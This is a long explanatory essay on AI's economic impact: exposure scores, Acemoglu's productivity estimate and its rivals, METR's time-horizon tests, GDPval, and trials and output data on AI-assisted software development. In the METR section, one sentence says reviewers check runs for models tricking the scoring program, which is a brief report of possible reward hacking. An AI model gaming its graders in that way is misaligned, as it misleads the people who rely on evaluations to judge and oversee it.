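Those ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The paper counted a task as directly exposed if ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. It put tasks that would need new software built around the model to meet that standard in a second category, and counted all others as unexposed.

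Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four need extra software. Its exposure is 20% if only the first group counts, 60% if both count fully, and 40% if the second group gets half weight. Eloundou and colleagues used the half-weight version for their main results, but the choice matters a great deal:

| What counts as exposed | Average share of an occupation's tasks | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
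|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 14% | 3% |
| Plus software-dependent tasks at half weight | 30% | 19% |
| Plus software-dependent tasks at full weight | 46% | 49% |

The researchers rated the activities that clearly needed physical work. Contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated most of the others, and GPT-4 rated every task separately. On the half-weight measure, GPT-4's ratings matched the human ratings about two-thirds of the time. The contractors knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. That was a problem for activities such as carrying out sales transactions, which a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does on a computer.

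The most quoted result is that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. Halving the time spent on a tenth of one's work saves only about 5% of the working week, or two hours out of forty. Eloundou and colleagues said that they were not predicting when anyone would develop or adopt the technology, and that their measure did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that later studies often left out these warnings when they used the scores to discuss which workers and regions were at risk.

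### How stable are the scores?

Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric, and the models' estimates of average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Small technical choices also affect the estimates. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), changing how the index weights tasks reduces the number of workers in highly exposed occupations from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

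Different measures agree on which jobs are least exposed. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that Yale's Budget Lab compared seven measures. All gave plumbers minimal exposure, but they disagreed more about the most exposed jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a measure whose correlation with the 2023 scores is about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without physical tasks, the correlation drops to about 0.4. Exposure scores are therefore good at separating office work from manual work, but much less reliable at ranking the cognitive jobs that matter most for this question.

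One way to get better ratings is to ask people who do the work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The ILO drew on 1,640 Polish workers' judgements about the kinds of tasks they do, which experts then reviewed. It estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% were in the highest exposure category.

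Murugan and colleagues found that countries with more exposed workforces use AI more. Their exposure index runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and a 0.10 increase is associated with a 19-percentage-point increase in the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Part of this must be because rich countries have both more office jobs and better access to computers. Still, the result suggests that exposure scores help predict where people will use AI first.

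### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu estimated growth from exposure by multiplying the share of affected tasks by the average cost saving, a shortcut that relies on a version of Hulten's theorem.

Acemoglu used three inputs:

- About 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed, according to the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images.
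- The average cost saving is about 14.4%. Experiments with writers and call-centre workers found labour savings averaging 27%, but labour is only about half the cost of the affected tasks.

Multiplying them gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade. The table shows how the result changes when one input is varied at a time, and then when several are varied together.

| Change | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving | TFP gain over ten years |
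|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More exposed tasks | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 50% | 2.3% |
| All exposed tasks, larger saving | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Of the single changes, assuming that firms automate every exposed task produces the largest gain. The 23% share it replaces is also the least certain input, because it depends on prices and business decisions that nobody can observe in advance. No single change raises the gain above 3%, or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

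The formula is accurate only for small savings. If the cost of 20% of the economy's tasks halves and firms keep using tasks in the same proportions, a unit of output costs 10% less, so productivity rises by 11%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, firms use more of the cheaper tasks and productivity rises by 15%. Spread over a decade, these gains add 1.1–1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about what Syverson found for earlier general-purpose technologies.

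Acemoglu's calculation covers only existing tasks that become cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The obvious candidates are new products and faster scientific research, and judging by the growth models, the effect of faster research could be very large. Acemoglu can reasonably reply that discoveries usually take more than ten years to affect the whole economy, but this defence is weaker if AI speeds up both the research and its application.

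### Why other estimates are higher

Karger and colleagues list several rivals to Acemoglu's estimate, and the table shows what each one measures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton | GDP and productivity | 1.5% by 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 points a year |
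| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 points a year |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Its forecast of a 1.5% gain in GDP is close to Acemoglu's 1.1–1.6%, which includes the effect of the extra equipment firms would buy. Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.66% is for productivity and excludes that effect.

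The two OECD estimates also mostly agree. Because firms add equipment as TFP rises, the 2024 range corresponds to 0.4–1.0 points of labour productivity if labour's share of income is 0.6. The OECD economists allow for a drag on growth from industries that AI barely affects. As AI makes legal documents cheaper, for example, people spend more of their income on services such as haircuts, where productivity hardly improves.

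The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect larger productivity gains than Acemoglu, although they also rely on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Karger and colleagues attribute Aghion and Bunel's range to different assumptions about adoption and how many tasks are profitable to automate. Estimates within that range don't require extreme assumptions. If half of all tasks are exposed and firms automate 70% of those, Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4% gives a gain of 5% over ten years, or 0.5 percentage points a year. With the same exposure and adoption, a gain of 1.3 points a year would require a saving of about 39%.

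Aghion and Bunel add that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### Inputs that are out of date

All three of Acemoglu's inputs describe AI from 2023 or earlier. Eloundou and colleagues had in mind the GPT-3.5 models then available in ChatGPT. They treated image reading as an add-on, but ordinary chatbots can now read images. Much of the software their second category required also exists now. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps their categories but redefines them for AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps using other software. Ratings from 2023 are therefore probably too low for many cognitive tasks.

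The 23% figure fits language models even less well. A vision system for checking parts in a factory usually has to be built for that one purpose, so it pays only where many workers do the same task. A law firm can use the same language model as a software company. Running costs do matter, for example with robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models need no new machinery in the workplace, so 23% seems too low for them, but legal rules, checking and reorganisation could keep the true figure well below 100%.

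The 14.4% saving comes from experiments with early assistants, and today's models can do more of the work. On the other hand, experimenters tend to choose tasks with a clear right answer. Acemoglu lowers the estimate further because many of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn. Updating all the inputs would probably raise the estimate severalfold, but it would still be far below explosive growth.

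### Measures based on use and on direct tests

Anthropic's 2026 measure of actual use, "observed exposure", counts a task as covered if AI could speed it up according to the 2023 ratings and it appears often enough in people's work with Claude. Under the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but only 33% are covered. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers have none. One uncovered task is authorising drug refills, which a language model could clearly speed up but Anthropic has not seen Claude do.

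The 33% could understate or overstate the share of work that AI does. It leaves out everyone who uses a competitor's model, but it also counts a task as covered even if most people who do that task have never used AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) adds that a score built partly from theoretical ratings isn't independent evidence of adoption.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched public ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks and found that only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least 75% of their tasks. An earlier study of Claude usage had found 4%.

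Somerstep and colleagues also tested an AI agent, using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 workplace requests generated from O*NET tasks in nine occupations. The agent usually followed the right sequence of steps, scoring 4.08 out of 5 on average, but only about 60% of the required actions in other software were correct. This test is better evidence of ability than a rating because the AI has to attempt the task. But Kimi also wrote the requests and simulated the software and the user, and a language model graded the results, so the setting was far from a real office.

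The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), released on 27 August, sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to TechInformed, it combines three theoretical measures with two based on use of Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and places 206 occupations in the top group. The categories are relative, so "very high" means more exposed than other occupations and doesn't correspond to a fixed share of an occupation's work.

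The Bureau warns against reading the categories as forecasts of job losses. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the top group, yet it expects employment to grow by almost 4% in the first occupation and fall by 5% in the second between 2025 and 2035. The underlying measures also mostly treat tasks as independent of one another, but a plumber's customer still needs someone to fix the leak even if AI writes the quote and books the appointment.

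The employment projections provide little evidence of how fast AI will spread. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau explains that it assumes productivity will grow in line with past experience and adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. Using the projections to argue that AI will change work slowly therefore mostly repeats that assumption.

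## Tests of AI on professional tasks

Researchers test how often AI gets work right, which exposure scores don't show, by giving models tasks that take skilled people hours or days and checking the results. The best-known tests come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and mostly involve software. Others cover a much wider range of jobs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was hard to tell what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

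METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

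Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model tricked the scoring program. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ T)),

where p is the chance of success, T is the task's length, and a and b are constants that METR estimates from the data. Longer tasks are harder, so b is negative. The chance of success is 50% when a + b log₁₀ T is zero, which makes the horizon 10^(−a/b).

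A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and a model's chances vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore solve at most about two-thirds of these tasks.

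| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper uses new, much longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. People needed eight hours or less for most of the original tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated by February.

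Estimates near the limit of what a test can measure are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The apparent slowdown between the last two rows of the table is therefore poor evidence that progress slowed, especially because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, Cotra thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, but it was measured on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind.

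### When the horizon would reach a month or a year

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H*/27) months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | After 9 months, September 2027 | After 22 months, autumn 2028 |
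| 4.2 months (from 1 hour to 27 between March 2025 and November 2026) | After 11 months, October 2027 | After 26 months, early 2029 |
| 7 months (roughly the trend for 2019–2025 that Cotra cites) | After 18 months, mid-2028 | After 43 months, mid-2030 |

These dates assume that the trend stays steady. Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and METR sees no sign of a slowdown. But the trend partly reflects very fast growth in the computing power that companies use for training, which can't continue indefinitely. Progress could also get faster if AI speeds up AI research.

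The starting figure of 27 hours is less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At METR's doubling time, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

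Reliability matters more. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail at half of all month-long tasks, so few employers would give it a month of work unless they could quickly tell whether it had succeeded.

The horizon is also measured mostly on software tasks with checkable results. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's, it is about two years behind at the growth rate METR estimates. That delay is short compared with those for steam or electricity, but it would be much longer if the field's horizon also grew more slowly.

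METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be divided into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. A bookkeeper's year is more like those thousand problems than like one 2,000-hour project. A model therefore doesn't need a one-year horizon to do most of a bookkeeper's work. Even a model with that horizon may be unable to do the work if it depends on phone calls and half-remembered agreements with clients. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises social media posts that treat METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

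### Tests in other occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which was which.

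The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached 71% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. The person who wrote each task had already decided what the client needed and collected the relevant files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. A score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 83% of the work in those occupations.

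Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of tests in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* to study whether AI improves broadly or in sudden jumps. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, choosing only those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task, had five of 41 models attempt each example, and asked people with experience of the work to score the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better.

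Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The results for some of the main cognitive occupations were similar, although the tasks differed greatly in length:

| Occupations | Average time for a person (hours) | Answers acceptable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 | 63.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 14.1 | 57.4% |
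| Management | 16.8 | 56.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | 55.6% |
| Legal | 10.1 | 49.8% |

These averages include small and old models, so they understate what the best models could do. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to over 70%.

### Waves, tides and what a doubling means

The title of the paper by Mertens and colleagues refers to two ways AI could improve. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, improving models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, which hits workers who do those tasks like a crashing wave. If success rates fall only slightly with length, models get a little better at tasks of all lengths, like a rising tide.

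On METR's curve, a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, on METR's slope, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length would succeed at only about 34% of tasks ten times as long. On their own slope, it would succeed at 53%. They found the same gentle slope for older and newer models, and no occupational group had a slope nearly as steep as METR's.

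This makes horizons from different tests hard to compare. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's. But doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points, so this growth is equivalent to a gain of 8–10 points a year in the success rate. Mertens and colleagues treat the success rate as the better measure of progress.

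At that pace, leading models would produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, and almost always match an average worker by about 2035. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as before.

Real office work may not show such a flat curve. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and answered in no more than 700 words. When a task takes a person 20 hours, much of that time may go on finding information, and the finished product is often longer than 700 words. The test conditions could therefore have made the long tasks much easier. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt the models on longer tasks, and that most answers fell well below it. That is a reasonable reply about the limit, but it doesn't address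 the fact that the models didn't have to find the information themselves.

The difference from METR's results may also be real. One mistake in a long chain of steps can make a bug fix fail, but a management memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. If this is right, software developers could see sudden changes while managers see gradual ones.

### Results on real work

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well AI agents do tasks from the company's researchers. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

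A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly three hours or less, about a ninth of METR's figure. If the horizon on real work were always a ninth of the horizon on METR's tests, it would lag by about 11 months, so the extrapolated dates would be at most a year later.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger and growing. Naam uses a conversion from general benchmark scores to METR's scale and compares horizons at 80% reliability. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend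 implied.

The argument is persuasive about reliability but weaker as a criticism of METR, because the long horizons come from a conversion, not from METR's own measurements. The internal trend may also understate progress, because employees probably give agents harder work as they improve, which can keep the success rate flat. Harder work doesn't explain why agents still need so much help, though. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents worked for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

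Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a small research organisation with unusual work, so this is weak evidence about offices in general. It is still a useful check on GDPval, because an AI can win most blind comparisons on prepared tasks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

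### Why test scores and usefulness differ

METR's tests favour the AI in some ways. The human testers are new to each problem, so a task that takes them two hours might take half an hour for an employee who knows the company's code. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to only half an hour of that employee's work. Real work also has vaguer goals than these tests. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Tests that give AI whole freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, come closer to real work.

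Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a report takes an analyst four hours. An AI drafts it in minutes, but the analyst needs an hour to check the draft and has to write the report from scratch if the draft is bad. With a 50% success rate, the average report takes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours, 25% less than without the AI. If checking takes two hours, there is no saving. The AI saves time only if checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the original time. At a 90% success rate, a two-hour check would still leave a 40% saving. Higher reliability can therefore raise productivity more than a longer time horizon can.

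Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, far more than most employees cost. Time horizons measure difficulty but don't include the price of computing.

Other features make the tests understate what AI can do. METR calculates each task's length from successful human attempts only, and ErnestScribbler finds that including failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%. Once a test is saturated, as METR's old tasks were, it can't measure further progress. Mertens and colleagues tested models that could not open files or use other software, which today's agents do routinely. Employers can also reorganise work to suit the AI, for example by writing down informal rules that it would otherwise miss.

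### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The tests on which AI does best usually have answers that a program can check. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well for code and mathematics but is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic or a marketing strategy, where it may take months to see whether a choice succeeded and people may disagree about whether it did.

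In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but unevenly. If they are right, extrapolating METR's main trend will increasingly overestimate how quickly AI takes over work that depends on judgement.

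METR's November update gives this view some support. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that needed judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results.

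But the models are also improving at open-ended work. METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The gap between the two kinds of performance can still widen while both improve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to judge each result, they often disagree, and a change between verbal ratings can't be converted into a doubling time.

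## Software: experiments and output data

Automation has gone further in software development than in any other occupation. Software output is also unusually easy to measure, because developers keep their code in systems that record every change. A commit is one saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to the shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it before merging it. A release is a version that people can install. Researchers can count all three to check whether faster coding leads to more finished software.

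### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Early experiments gave developers set exercises, and those with AI finished 21–56% faster. One exercise was to write a very simple web server, which is unlike most paid work and close to examples that appear many times in models' training data. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial, tested AI on real work instead. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded the time they spent. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

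Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, splitting work into smaller pieces or producing longer code with AI could not improve the result. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the setting explains part of the slowdown. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had knowledge of unwritten conventions that the AI lacked. AI could well have helped the same people with a new project or unfamiliar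 code.

The trial was small, and models have improved a lot since, so the 19% is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' mistaken belief matters more, because many estimates of AI's effect still rely on asking people how much time it saves them.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

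The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to decline.

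Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each, on which AI saves 10%, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a saving of two-thirds. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers are missing, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

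Developers also began to run several AI agents at once. Someone who works on another task while an agent runs can't easily say how long the first task took. METR believes AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The refusals are some evidence that AI is useful, but they could also mean that working with AI is more pleasant, as some developers in the first trial reported. METR could assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer. It could also set the tasks itself, but that would make the trial less realistic.

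Other methods don't need a comparison group working without AI, but they require someone to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR had a language model do this for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI did the same for 41 engineers who build OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, the engineers produced work on 8% of their working days that would have taken an engineer an estimated 24 hours or more by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats such figures as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

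The same problem shows up when people estimate their own gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart may save days compared with building it by hand, but might never have built it without AI.

### A company that ordered twice the output

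In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
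| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request (lines) | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests the company attributes to AI | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer had therefore doubled by the tenth month. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the starting level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI could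 have caused it, so AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times the starting level in total.

Even that range is uncertain, because the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into more pull requests, but the typical request got larger. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence against a slow one, because people only revert faults they have noticed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle and approved more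 of them without comment. He and colleagues could not measure defects or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

They regard the result as an upper bound for the industry. The company set no limit on AI spending, and the bill for its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The gain from adoption was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old and complex projects.

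### From lines of code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage after the pull request, up to the finished product, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request.

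Demirer and colleagues also had trouble finding people without AI, because many developers who seem not to use it may do so privately. They therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. The table shows the sum of the effects of the three kinds of tool, estimated in separate groups.

| Output | Level after adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
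| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. People tend to adopt new tools when they are busy, which could exaggerate the estimated gains. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, commits stayed about 23% higher. That is far less than the 109% for interactive agents, but not negligible compared with the 30% rise in releases.

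The gain shrinks for a different reason at each stage:

- **Writing.** AI tends to write longer code than people do, so 17 times as many lines is not 17 times as much work.
- **Review.** Someone has to read the code, and the company that He and colleagues studied kept up only by having AI review most of it.
- **Testing and finishing.** Becker and colleagues found that AI agents of early 2025 could often write the core of a change but left out tests and documentation.
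- **Deciding what to build.** More code helps only if it does something that users need. Staff at Anthropic now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).
- **Demand.** People have to find the finished product and want to use it.

Demirer and colleagues model the chain up to release with a formula. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A*, and people put the same effort into the next stage, output there rises by a factor of

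(0.75*A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human attention. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, predicts 9% more releases, and the measured increase was 10%. Even if *A* were infinite, the formula would predict only 9.5% more releases. Autocomplete had therefore already delivered nearly all the gains possible from faster typing, and further gains have to come from tools that help with the later stages.

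Interactive agents seem to help there, since they raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. The model has only two parameters, fitted to five measurements, but it is some of the most direct evidence for the bottlenecks in the growth models of Jones and others. It also suggests that the gap between code and releases will narrow if AI learns to review, test and publish software reliably.

The last stage is harder to automate. Apple's App Store gained 30,000–50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New apps also increased on Google Play and in the Chrome extension store. But the total use that each month's new apps got in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

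Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users simply don't find them. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI helps most. An app that a teacher builds for one class can be useful without getting ten ratings. As with cloth and bank branches, the effect on jobs depends partly on how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper, and the evidence from consumer apps is discouraging so far.

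### Better models or more practice?

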